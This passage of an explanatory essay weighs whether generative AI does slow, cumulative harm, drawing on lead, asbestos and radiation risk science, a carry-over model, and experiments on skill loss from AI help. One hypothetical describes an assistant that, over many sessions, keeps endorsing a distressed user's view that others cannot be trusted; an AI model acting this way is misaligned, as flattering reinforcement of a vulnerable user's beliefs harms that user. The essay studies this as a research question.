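# Whether Generative AI Does Cumulative Harm, and How to Find Out

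## The claim that AI does harm slowly

Much of the worry about artificial intelligence (AI) concerns single events, such as a chatbot giving somebody a dangerous instruction or a company's system leaking private records. An investigator can later point to the moment when the event happened. Other harms build up through a very large number of small exposures, none of which has an effect that a doctor or a court would notice. In *Cognitive Pollution Revisited* (2026), Greg Wilson, who writes about teaching software engineering, says that leaded petrol lowered the IQs of a generation of children although no single tank of it did a measurable injury.

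Several writers now argue that AI does this slower kind of harm, and some compare AI to lead, asbestos or other poisons. The comparison is a hypothesis that may hold for some effects of AI but not others.

### Who is exposed, and how

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or computer code on request, using patterns extracted from very large collections of such material. Its best-known form is the chatbot. OpenAI's ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, up from a little over 900 million in February, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, with 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *微软报告*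 (2026). Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) explains that the company makes these estimates by adjusting usage data from its own products for market share, internet access and population.

Totals like these don't show how unevenly people use the tools. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* reports that 51% of US adults surveyed in February 2026 used no chatbot and 24% used one every day. Only 4% used one "almost constantly". People also use chatbots for different purposes, and one adult in ten turned to them for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

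If exposure means any contact with an AI system or its output, using AI is only part of it. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) borrow the distinction between personal and ambient exposure from air pollution research. Personal exposure is a person's deliberate use of AI tools, such as asking a chatbot about a rash. Ambient exposure is contact with AI through the surrounding information and institutions, and it reaches people who have never opened a chatbot. For example, an insurer's software may decide their claim, or a hospital's software may set how long they wait in the emergency department. Parikh and colleagues count older predictive systems like these as well as generative ones. AI-written text that people come across without looking for it is usually more relevant to the argument about slow harm.

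Search engines show people a lot of AI-written text. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reports that, by Google's own count, more than 2.5 billion people a month now use the AI summaries in its search results. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to share it, and found that 58% had made at least one Google search in March 2025 that produced such a summary. That figure and the 51% who use no chatbot come from different samples almost a year apart, so combining them is imprecise. But if both held at once, at least 9% of American adults would use no chatbot and still have been shown an AI-written answer within a single month.

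Personal exposure can also become ambient exposure for other people. A person who pastes a chatbot's answer into a forum exposes everyone who reads the thread. Parikh and colleagues conclude that "not using AI" does not mean "not exposed to AI", so researchers can't assume that non-users are an unexposed comparison group.

They borrow the methods of pollution research without assuming that AI is toxic. Unlike soot, AI can help people as well as harm them. They expect that the effect may depend on the dose (the amount of exposure in a period), with moderate use doing good and extreme use doing damage. They also worry that the pollution analogy will make ordinary use look like a disease.

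### From asbestos to "cognitive pollution"

The comparison of AI with asbestos is older than ChatGPT. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who studies the internet, made it on 18 June 2019 at a conference on precision medicine in Boston. The programme, Harvard Medical School's *Precision Medicine 2019* (2019), lists Zittrain on a panel about whether policy or the patient is in control. The health news outlet STAT reported the remark the next day, and Mathias (2019) repeated it in *What if healthcare AI is the next asbestos?*. Zittrain said that AI was everywhere in health care, although "at no point did you explicitly install it", and that it might have latent bad effects that people would regret only when it was too hard to remove. In Harvard Gazette's *AI revolution in medicine* (2020), Zittrain made the comparison again but added a condition, saying that AI in health care could be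 like asbestos if "done wrong".

This is a narrower claim than people now take it to be. Zittrain had in mind medical software with hidden faults, and one of the examples was an image classifier that mistook a picture of a cat for guacamole after students had changed a few pixels. The analogy has three parts: the thing spreads without anyone deciding that it should, its bad effects come late, and it is hard to remove. It does not imply that a patient's hundredth encounter with the software does more damage than the first. A fault in widely used software can injure many people simply by recurring, without harm building up in any of them.

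Wilson makes a broader version of the claim in three blog posts. The first, *Cognitive Pollution* (2025), reports on a talk at the University of Zurich about how to teach young programmers about risk. Courses usually teach single disasters such as the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses, or the Ariane 5 rocket, which a software error destroyed on its first flight. Wilson would rather teach tetraethyl lead (the additive in leaded petrol), asbestos and the opioid epidemic. In those cases, deliberate choices put hundreds of millions of people at greater risk, but the people who made them escaped personal blame because the risk was statistical.

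The second post, *Cognitive Pollution* (2026), opens with a benefit. Wilson used the chatbot Claude to build three small teaching tools in under two hours, which would have taken at least a couple of days by hand. Wilson then makes three comparisons. The first is to a flight from Toronto to London and Edinburgh, which emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide and does no measurable harm by itself. The second is to synthetic opioids, which have destroyed hundreds of thousands of lives but were also the only thing that made the last months of Wilson's brother's life bearable. The third is to asbestos, which caused the brother's cancer decades after he worked as a teenager cleaning up at a sawmill.

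Carbon dioxide from travel, asbestos and opioids illustrate three different kinds of slow or scattered harm. The carbon dioxide from a passenger's trip adds to a shared stock in the atmosphere, but nothing builds up in the passenger. Asbestos injures the person who breathed it, after a long latency (the delay between exposure and visible harm). Opioids relieve some patients and badly harm others, and the relief does not cancel the harm. AI might resemble any of these, or none, and evidence that it resembles one is not evidence that it resembles the other two.

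*Cognitive Pollution Revisited* shifts the emphasis to liability. Courts look for a direct and proximate cause. Harm spread over millions of exposures and several decades rarely has one, so companies gain from keeping it hard to attribute, as the tobacco industry did when it paid for research meant to create doubt. This seems a fair account of how a real diffuse harm could go unpunished, but it doesn't show that any particular harm is real, since a harmless product would have no traceable victims either. Wilson states flatly that AI is already causing harm, but the posts contain no measurement of it. The main example, young men who learn false and dangerous ideas about consent from chatbots, is a scenario set in 2035. Wilson admits to not knowing how to regulate any of this.

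By 2026 the idea had reached academic journals and preprints as well as blogs. Besides the epidemiological framework of Parikh and colleagues, Šucha's paper describes AI as a "mental contaminant", and Bogen's essay uses PFAS, a family of very long-lasting industrial chemicals, as its model. How well either comparison holds depends partly on the science of lead, where researchers eventually measured the damage.

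### Why acceptable answers do not settle the matter

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) give the most careful statement of the general worry in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. They are concerned about how developers test AI systems. A tester collects a sample of outputs, looks for unacceptable ones, and calls the system safe if there are none. Li and colleagues accept that such a test can show something about the outputs, but deny that it shows anything about what happens to a person who uses the system every day for a year.

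Li and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading of events and stays within the rules, so a reviewer who saw only one reply would approve it. But over many sessions, the assistant may keep endorsing the same account and adapting to the explanations the user accepts, until other readings become hard to consider. They present this as a possibility to investigate and do not claim that assistants generally behave this way.

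The reviewer misses the trajectory, meaning the sequence of uses, their timing and context, and the changes in both the system and the person along the way. The paper uses the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on such a history because attention goes to vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents. Testing longer conversations is not enough by itself, since a tester who looks at ten turns but grades only the last answer still ignores the history.

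Li and colleagues give three reasons why people overlook harm of this kind. The first is salience. People can copy and share a dangerous answer, but they can't do that with a gradual loss of confidence in their own judgement. The second is the difficulty of attribution. If someone grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated, or both. The third is the difficulty of measurement. A test of outputs has a clear target and a scoring procedure that others can repeat, but researchers studying changes in people have to choose an outcome, a baseline and a length of time. They can also miss harm to one group if they average over all users, or find harm that isn't there if they search through subgroups.

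Li and colleagues draw on evidence from social media, which researchers have studied for longer. People choose what to read partly because of what they already think, and what they read then affects what they think and choose next. This loop doesn't necessarily escalate, because other influences can weaken it. Its effects may also vary between people. One study of adolescents found that social media use was associated with better momentary well-being in some, worse in others, and little or no difference in the rest. A chatbot might strengthen the loop, since it can tailor its reply to the user's latest objection and, if it has a memory, carry a mistaken assumption from one session into the next. Li and colleagues call this a hypothesis about design and offer no comparison of effect sizes.

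They also warn against the opposite mistake of treating repetition as evidence of harm. Practice and most teaching consist of repetition. People ask for advice because they want it to change what they believe or do. Studies of AI companions have found that users feel less lonely for a while after a session. Anyone who alleges harm must therefore say which outcome would count as adverse and show that AI use is related to it.

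Under this requirement, a well-designed study that finds no change in the stated outcome counts against the claim. Otherwise, the three reasons for overlooking slow harm would explain away any failure to find it, and the study would be taken as further proof that the harm is hard to detect. Li and colleagues have shown that finding nothing harmful in a system's outputs does not settle whether sustained use does harm, no harm, or good.

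They discuss at length the objection that following users over time costs money and may delay useful products. They reply that the amount of evidence required should depend on the product, so that a tool for one isolated task needs far less than a persistent personal adviser. They do not treat slow harms as equal to catastrophes, though they draw on Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative existential risk, in which many lesser harms together cause a disaster.

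### The argument in four premises

These authors differ in what they fear, but the argument that AI is a slow poison needs the same four premises in every version:

1. A single exposure to AI has a small bad effect on some outcome that one can name.
2. These effects persist until the next exposure, or feed on each other.
3. Exposure is frequent and widespread.
4. Nothing offsets or corrects the effects in time.

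For example, a student might have a chatbot write her weekly essay. Each time, she loses a little practice (premise 1), and she has not made up the loss by the time the next essay is due (premise 2). She does this every week, and so do her classmates (premise 3). No exam, teacher or ambition of her own makes her write unaided often enough to catch up (premise 4). After three years she writes noticeably worse than she would have without the chatbot.

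The argument for a given effect fails if any one of its four premises is false, however secure the other three are. If reading the chatbot's draft teaches the student as much as writing her own would have, there is no loss to add up. If she recovers within the week, she is slightly rusty every week but no rustier in the third year than in the first. If she uses the chatbot this way only twice a year, the damage is small, and if she is the only one in her class who does, it is limited to her. If her course includes regular essays written in class, she repairs the loss as she goes. Even if the argument fails, it does not follow that AI is harmless, because the leak and the dangerous answer do harm without any accumulation.

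The figures on use bear only on premise 3, and they support "widespread" better than "frequent", because about three-quarters of American adults do not use a chatbot daily. What counts as frequent depends on how long an effect lasts, which is the subject of premise 2. Weekly use would be frequent if an effect lasted a month, but not if it lasted an hour.

AI looks least like asbestos on Premise 4. Asbestos stays in the wall until somebody cuts it out, but a single update to a model can change the exposure of millions of people at once, as Parikh and colleagues observe. This makes a problem easier to correct once someone has noticed it, though an update could spread a new fault just as quickly. Another question is what may count as an offset. Wilson saved a couple of days on the teaching tools but came away with only a high-level understanding of how they work. Saving time does not restore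 understanding, so whether it makes up for the gap is a value judgement that measuring either one cannot settle.

The four premises must all be true of the same effect in the same people. An argument that takes the first from an experiment on essay writing, the second from research on social media and the third from ChatGPT's user numbers could describe a harm that nobody suffers. Even a reader who thinks each premise is 70% likely, given the ones before it, should think the conclusion is only about 24% likely. But that figure is for one particular harm, and there are many candidates, so the chance that at least one of them meets all four conditions could be much higher.

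## How repeated small doses add up

A slow poison differs from a frequent nuisance because its effects last until the next exposure (premise 2). Toxicologists have long studied this kind of build-up, and lead is one of the best-known cases.

### Lead, alcohol and half-life

For many substances, the body removes a roughly fixed share of what it holds each day. If someone takes in the same amount every day, the level in the body and the daily loss both rise until the loss equals the intake. The level then stays steady. It is higher for substances with a longer half-life, which is the time the body needs to remove half of what it holds.

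Lead's half-life in the body depends on which tissue holds it. ATSDR's *Toxicokinetics, Susceptible Populations, Biomarkers, Chemical Interactions*, a chapter from the US government's profile of lead, gives a half-life of one week to two years in blood and one to two decades in bone. About 94% of the lead in an adult's body is in the bones, and it can return to the blood years later, for instance during pregnancy or menopause. The same intake also gives children a larger dose than adults, because children absorb 40–50% of the water-soluble lead they swallow and adults absorb 3–10%.

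Alcohol, by contrast, leaves the body quickly. The liver clears a glass of wine in a few hours, so somebody who drinks one every evening starts each evening with none of the previous day's alcohol. But heavy drinkers can still develop cirrhosis over many years, because the injury to the liver outlasts the alcohol that caused it. Alcohol is the relevant comparison for AI because a chatbot leaves no substance behind, and only its effects can carry over, such as a lost habit or a changed belief.

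### What researchers found about lead and IQ

One of the main studies of low-level lead exposure pooled data on 1,333 children in the United States, Mexico, Australia and Yugoslavia, from seven groups that the original investigators had followed from birth or infancy (Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, 2005, *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function*). It compared the lead in the children's blood with their IQ scores, mostly measured at ages five to seven. A rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 30 micrograms per decilitre (μg/dL) was associated with a loss of 6.9 IQ points (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 9.4).

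More than half of that loss came at the bottom of the range. An increase from 2.4 to 10 μg/dL was associated with a loss of 3.9 points, compared with 1.9 points from 10 to 20 and 1.1 from 20 to 30. Lanphear and colleagues found no threshold below which lead appeared harmless. Before 1970, doctors considered exposure undue only at 60 μg/dL or more, a level that often came with colic, anaemia or worse. US health authorities repeatedly lowered that figure, to 10 in 1991, and this study found losses even below 10.

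The children were not exposed to lead at random, so other disadvantages could explain part of the gap. Lanphear and colleagues adjusted for the mother's IQ and education, the child's birth weight, the study site and a score for how stimulating the home was. The association was about 70% stronger before they adjusted for these family and birth factors. They acknowledge that an observational study can't prove cause by itself, and they also rely on experiments with rodents and monkeys.

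The result was least certain at the lowest exposures, because only 103 of the children had never had a reading of 7.5 μg/dL or more. Ernhart, originally one of the investigators, objected that three of the four measures of lead showed no significant association with IQ among the least exposed children. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006), in *Lead and IQ in Children*, replied that the team had agreed in advance to limit the number of statistical tests by relying on whichever measure best predicted IQ. *Erratum* (Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, 2019) corrected mistakes in the Boston data, which had changed the estimates only slightly. The finding has held up, but establishing it took a blood test, seven long studies and a large body of animal research.

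### A simple model of carry-over

The same reasoning works for effects as for substances. Suppose that each day of exposure adds 1 unit of some effect, and that a share r of whatever has built up is still there the next day. The total is 1 after the first day, 1 + r after the second, and 1 + r + r² after the third. After n days it is

1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

If r is less than 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − r). At the ceiling, the amount that fades each day equals the 1 unit added. If r equals 1, nothing fades, and the total is n.

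| Carry-over r | Time for half to fade | After 1 day | After 30 days | After 1 year | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 day | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 days | 1 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 69 days | 1 | 26.0 | 97.4 | 100 |
| 1 | never | 1 | 30 | 365 | none |

The first-day values are the same in every row. We therefore cannot estimate r from an experiment that measures the effect of one session, so we cannot predict whether the effect will end up twice as large or a hundred times as large.

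A month-long trial does better, but it can still miss most of a persistent effect. If r = 0.5, the effect would reach practically its full size during the trial. If r = 0.99, it would reach 26 units of an eventual 100, and the researchers might reasonably call the result small. They would also struggle to tell r = 0.99 from r = 1, which would produce 30 units, even though only the r = 0.99 effect eventually levels off. A washout would help separate persistent effects from brief ones. Thirty days after the last exposure, 74% of the effect would remain if r were 0.99, and almost none if r were 0.5.

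The value of r also depends on how far apart the exposures are. An effect that keeps 90% of its size from one day to the next keeps only 48% from one week to the next, so a daily user would approach a ceiling of 10 units, while a weekly user would never carry more than about 2. Lead in bone, by contrast, has a half-life of 15 years, so its ceiling is about 7,900 days' worth of intake and takes decades to approach.

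### When later doses do less

In the model, the hundredth dose has as much effect as the first, but people often habituate, meaning that they respond less to something the more often they meet it. If each day's dose has only 90% of the effect of the previous day's, the total can never exceed 10 times the first dose's effect, even if none of it fades.

Habituation and fading together can make the total rise and then fall. If r is again 0.99 and each new dose has 90% of the strength of the last, the total peaks at just under 8 units around day 25 and drops to about 0.3 after a year. A month-long trial would measure the effect near its peak, so short trials can greatly overstate long-run harm as well as understate it.

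Recovery reduces the effect left by earlier doses, and it can be deliberate. Someone who practises a skill between sessions with a chatbot is lowering r on purpose. Some systems also tend to return to a set point. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues give the example of well-being, which often drifts back to its usual level after a change in life circumstances. A small push on such a system fades unless it moves the set point.

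Doses can also grow stronger with repetition. If losing a skill makes a person delegate more of the work, each loss increases the next day's exposure. The simple formula leaves out this compounding.

### Šucha's "mental contaminant"

*The silent accumulation* (Šucha, 2026), a theoretical paper by a researcher at the European University Institute, is the most detailed attempt to apply such ideas to AI. It covers recommendation feeds, predictive text, AI assistants and other systems that fall below the level of risk at which laws such as the EU's AI Act impose heavy duties. Šucha proposes that these systems may together wear down people's attention, emotional self-control, social ties, independent judgement and sense of identity, even if no single one does noticeable harm.

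Šucha describes a person's exposure along five dimensions:

- frequency, or how often the person deals with AI systems
- duration, both of each episode and over a lifetime
- intensity, or how strongly a system shapes thinking, for example by personalising what it shows
- diversity, or how many different systems the person uses at once
- developmental timing, since a child may be more vulnerable than an adult

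Frequency determines how many doses there are and how far apart they are. Duration and intensity affect the size of each dose. A child might respond more strongly and recover more slowly, so timing could change both the size of the effect and r.

The paper then distinguishes three forms of accumulation. In the additive form, the total is the sum of the separate effects, so two systems that each do a person 1 unit of harm do 2 units together. In the synergistic form, the systems amplify each other's effects, and the total might be 3. In the threshold form, neither system has a noticeable effect until total exposure passes a critical level, and then the effect rises sharply. Šucha also writes that cumulative effects exceed the sum of individual exposures, as if this were a general rule, but in the additive form they equal that sum.

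For each of the five kinds of harm, Šucha separates what researchers have observed from what is plausible and what is speculative. The observed evidence is modest, and for attention it consists mostly of small to moderate correlations. Šucha considers the evidence strongest for dependence in decision-making, where studies have linked satellite navigation use to poorer spatial memory. Much of this research concerns phones, navigation and social media, so it offers little direct evidence about generative AI.

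Šucha also lists findings that would weaken each hypothesis, which few writers on this subject do. The claim about attention would be weaker if studies that follow people over time found no change beyond what their initial traits explain, if populations with different exposure had similar attention, or if any changes proved fully reversible. The claim about judgement would be weaker if people who delegate heavily in one area decided just as well in others. The claim about emotional self-control depends on heavy users declining over time in a way that earlier differences between people cannot explain. The claim about empathy depends on empathy declining with AI-mediated contact even among people with the same total amount of social contact. The claim about identity would be weaker if exposure to personalisation were unrelated to how coherent people's sense of self is.

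Most of these are fair tests, but reversibility is a poor one. With r = 0.99, less than 3% of the effect would be left after a year without exposure, so it would count as reversible for most purposes. Yet a person who never stopped would approach the full 100 units. Full recovery after people stop would be very good news, but it would not show that the harm doesn't build up while they continue. Defenders of the threshold form, meanwhile, can explain away any null result by raising the critical level slightly, unless they name the level before the study begins.

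Šucha proposes up to three years of monitoring in groups with different amounts of exposure. Šucha accepts that the case for intensive regulation would be weaker if the monitoring found no significant associations.

### How a default assumption can decide the answer

Nobody yet has decades of data on people who use chatbots, so anyone who estimates the long-run effect has to make assumptions. Regulators of chemicals and radiation have had to do the same for half a century. In *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, Bogen (2026) argues that people who work on AI policy should learn from them.

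In the 1970s, US agencies produced very different estimates of risk from the same studies. The studies usually exposed animals to high doses, and the estimates differed because the agencies used different methods to extrapolate to the low doses people encounter. After years of lawsuits and public argument, the National Academy of Sciences produced a 1983 report known as the Red Book. It divides risk assessment into four steps: hazard identification (whether something can do harm), dose-response assessment (how the harm varies with the dose), exposure assessment (how much exposure people get) and risk characterization (what risk follows for them). Deciding what to do about the risk is a separate task called risk management, which requires value judgements about what risk is acceptable and what controlling it is worth.

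The second step depends on the shape of the dose-response curve. The harm may rise in a straight line from zero, stay at zero up to a threshold and then rise, or rise steeply at first and then flatten, as in the study of lead and IQ. High-dose data often fit several shapes equally well. The Red Book therefore discusses inference guidelines, which the National Academies' *Inference Guidelines for Risk Assessment* defines as explicit, predetermined choices for inferring human risk when data are not fully adequate. Such a guideline might specify which curve to use at low doses.

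The results for lead show how much the estimate depends on this choice. Suppose researchers had data only on children with 10 to 30 μg/dL of lead in their blood, and wanted to predict how a rise from 2.4 to 10 μg/dL would affect IQ. Across that range, from 10 to 30 μg/dL, IQ fell by 3.0 points, or 0.15 points per μg/dL. They would predict no loss if they assumed a threshold at 10 μg/dL, and a loss of 1.1 points if they extended a straight line to lower levels. The curve that Lanphear and colleagues fitted to data that included low exposures gives a loss of 3.9 points.

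The longest-running dispute over small doses is about radiation. High doses cause cancer, but at low doses it is much harder to tell whether radiation or something else caused a given cancer (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). Since the 1950s, regulators have used the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose, however small, adds a proportional risk. Critics prefer a model with a threshold below which radiation adds no risk, and some argue that low doses are beneficial. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected petitions from such critics in 2021. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reconsider the model, and Bogen objects that no new health data prompted the order.

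The commission has since proposed to drop a rule that rests on the model, which requires operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". The maximum doses would stay the same, and the commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the change would remove ambiguity without lowering safety, according to McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*. In late August the commission was still preparing to abandon the rule, according to Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*. Bogen concludes that "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions". This seems right where data are lacking, and it applies to cautious defaults as much as to lax ones.

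For AI, the most important default is probably the value of r. Suppose an experiment finds that one session lowers some score by 0.1 points. A reader who assumes that nothing carries over will conclude that daily use lowers the score by 0.1 points, while one who assumes r = 0.99 will conclude that it lowers the score by 10. Both conclusions depend on a value of r that the experiment didn't measure. Bogen's claim that some harms from AI "will surely accumulate at a low dose" also relies on a default, because the essay gives no measurement of accumulation.

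### Small shifts in an average

Even a modest effect can matter if it reaches a whole population. Psychologists scale IQ tests so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. If the scores follow a bell curve, 2.3% of people score below 70. If everybody lost 5 points, 4.8% would. Few people would notice the change in themselves, but the group below 70, who have the greatest difficulties, would more than double, growing by about 2.5 million in a country of 100 million people. The share of people above 130 would fall from 2.3% to 1.0%.

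This calculation assumes that everyone loses the same amount. If the same average loss fell mostly on people with high scores, far fewer would drop below 70. Conversely, a 5-point gain for everyone would cut the share below 70 to 1.0%. The calculation does not require losses to accumulate within a person, since a one-time loss of the same size would have the same result.

### The dispute over small effects in psychology

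Psychologists disagree about when a small effect in an experiment deserves attention. Many start from a calculation that Robert Abelson published in 1985. Funder and Ozer (2019) retell it in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*. Abelson worked out how closely a professional baseball player's batting skill is related to the result of a single turn at bat. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was only about 0.056. Teams still pay millions of dollars more for a good batter than a poor one, because a player bats about 550 times in a season and the small advantage adds up.

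Funder and Ozer think much of life works like this. They imagine an agreeable student who has just moved into a dormitory and has 20 social encounters a day. If her agreeableness has a correlation of 0.05 with the success of each encounter, she will reach 550 encounters in less than a month, and the effect should begin to show in her popularity.

In baseball, though, every hit stays on the record until the end of the season. The carry-over is 1 because of the rules of the game, and nothing has to build up in the batter. Whether the student's neighbours keep a similar tally of her friendliness is an empirical question. Funder and Ozer accept that some effects do not add up, for reasons that include habituation and the body's own regulation. They also describe a case in which the effect fades but its consequences accumulate. A woman comes home from a job she dislikes with less self-control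 than usual, and recovers by morning. Over two years, the slightly higher daily chance of a quarrel could still damage her marriage. A chatbot might likewise do lasting harm through decisions people make during a brief effect.

Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow went further in a later article, calling small effects the indispensable foundation of psychology. Anvari and colleagues worry that researchers now use such arguments to defend any effect. They found that 31 of the 48 works citing the article did so to justify the importance of some effect, and none considered arguments against its importance. They ask researchers to state which mechanisms would amplify an effect in ordinary life, which would counteract it, and why the amplifying ones should outweigh the others. For example, a person who meets many people with the same prejudice may gradually come to behave as they expect. But people also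 resist false views of themselves, so the effect of one prejudiced person in a laboratory can't simply be multiplied by the number of such people in the world.

Researchers who use the Implicit Association Test, which measures unconscious bias through reaction times, have claimed that its small effects accumulate. In *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) reply that these researchers have neither shown the accumulation nor specified how it would happen. Primbs and colleagues also warn that in large sets of psychological data almost everything correlates slightly with everything else, perhaps by as much as 0.10 in some fields. A correlation of 0.05 between chatbot use and some bad outcome might therefore not be evidence of harm.

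The critics have the stronger argument about AI. Abelson's calculation shows that a small effect can become important, but it takes evidence about a particular effect to show that it carries over. Anvari and colleagues apply the same standard to people who dismiss small effects, so anyone who says that users will habituate or recover needs evidence too.

### Where the comparison with poison breaks down

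Unlike lead, which has no known use in the body, AI can do good, and its benefits can accumulate by the same formula. Suppose a tool gives its user 1 unit of benefit a day with r = 0.5 and 0.1 units of harm a day with r = 0.99, and both can be measured on the same scale. On the first day she is 0.9 units better off. After 30 days the accumulated benefit is 2.0 units and the harm is 2.6, and the harm keeps rising towards 10. If instead the benefit were small and persistent and the harm were large and brief, the tool could do net harm at first but net good later. Exercise is similar, since soreness passes in a few days and fitness lasts longer.

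People also choose and adapt, which Šucha lists as a limitation of the analogy. A child can't tell that lead is lowering her IQ and move to a cleaner house. A programmer who notices that his skills are declining can stop using the assistant for a week, or use it more because working without it has become unpleasant. His dose depends partly on the effect of earlier doses. A model that takes the dose as fixed could therefore overestimate the harm to people who cut back and underestimate it for people who use the assistant more.

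Finally, AI models keep changing. Bogen notes that the physics of radiation exposure is stable, while a minor adjustment to an AI model can change how safe it is. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot several times during a study, so a value of r measured for one version may not hold for the next.

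## Skill and effort when AI does the work

Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for handing mental work to an outside tool, such as a shopping list, a calculator or a search engine. Generative AI can take over whole tasks that people used to learn from, such as writing essays, solving mathematics problems and programming. Some researchers worry that this offloading reinforces itself. A student who lets a chatbot do the hard part of her homework practises less and gets worse at doing it alone. The next assignment then looks harder, and she hands it over more readily.

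*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of how students use generative AI, calls this loop the "cognitive debt cycle" and presents it as a possibility. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest how the last step might work. Once AI has finished a task in seconds, people come to expect such tasks to take seconds, and doing one unaided feels like more effort than it used to. If this is right, the harm would compound. But neither paper followed people through the whole loop, so the evidence has to come from studies of its separate steps.

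### Losing a skill, never learning it, and giving up sooner

The loop could damage people in three ways, which are easy to confuse. The first is deskilling, which means losing a skill one already had, as when an experienced doctor gets worse at spotting tumours. The second is never developing a skill, as when a child never learns to write an essay. Brookings' *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026) proposes the term "cognitive stunting" for this, by analogy with children who grow too little because they are short of food. Third, people can keep a skill but give up sooner when a problem gets difficult.

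Researchers need different methods to detect deskilling, failure to learn and loss of persistence. They can detect deskilling by comparing people with their own earlier scores. A child who never learned a skill has no earlier score, so researchers must compare that child with similar children who learned without AI. To detect a loss of persistence, they have to record whether people tried, because a blank answer and a wrong one both score zero. Recovery may also differ, because people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, while somebody who never had it must start from the beginning.

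### Tests taken minutes after the help stops

Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments, each lasting about 15 minutes, with 1,222 Americans in total. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, and about half the participants could ask a chatbot that already had the solutions. The researchers then took the chatbot away without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People who had had access to the chatbot solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

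Part of that gap may be an artefact. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, and weak participants could pass with the chatbot's help, so the AI group may have kept more of them. The second experiment, with 667 people, avoided this by screening everyone on unaided problems beforehand. The gap in solving was smaller, with the AI group solving 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%. The AI group skipped 10% and the control group 7%, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, 201 people answered reading comprehension questions. Those who had been given the chatbot solved 76% of the final questions, against 89% in the control group, and skipped 8%, against 1%. The effect on unaided performance therefore appeared in all three experiments, but the effect on persistence was unclear in the largest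 one.

People in the second experiment also reported how they had used the chatbot:

| Group | Share of AI group | Solved unaided | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use the chatbot | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | – | 77% | 7% |

Hint users did about as well as people who never had a chatbot, and nearly all the damage was among those who asked for answers. All four groups scored similarly on the three easy screening problems, so a difference in initial skill is unlikely to explain this. But people chose how to use the chatbot, and those problems can't measure how conscientious somebody is. Non-users did better than the control group, which suggests that such differences matter, because ignoring a chatbot should have much the same effect as not having one. There was also no penalty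 for skipping problems, and pay did not depend on correct answers, so some people may have skipped problems they would have attempted in an exam.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Access to GPT-4 during mathematics practice raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores in a later unaided exam by 17%, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026). *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a second version, which gave teacher-designed hints, largely removed the harm. Bastani and colleagues assigned students to the versions, so their study is better evidence for hints than Liu and colleagues' comparison of self-sorted groups.

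Adults learning a new skill at work can have the same trouble. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who knew Python but had never used Trio, an add-on library for it. Everyone had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and one group had an AI assistant that could write the code. On a quiz right afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance.

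Anthropic, the AI company that ran this study, reports that twelve of the engineers relied on the assistant to write or fix their code and averaged less than 40% on the quiz. Seven asked only conceptual questions and averaged 65%, about the same as the engineers who had no assistant. The groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own methods, but the pattern resembles the one among hint users.

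Each of these experiments gave the unaided test in the same session as the AI help, so it measured only the after-effect of a single session. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the impairment lasts for hours, let alone days. Lost motivation might return overnight. An engineer who failed to learn a concept won't know it until she meets it again, but the gap between her and the control group can still narrow, because people in the control group forget.

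### Whether experienced doctors got worse

The most prominent evidence of deskilling comes from 19 endoscopists in Poland, each of whom had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Their clinics introduced an AI system that analyses the video during the procedure and flags adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The system was available only on some days. In the three months before it arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*).

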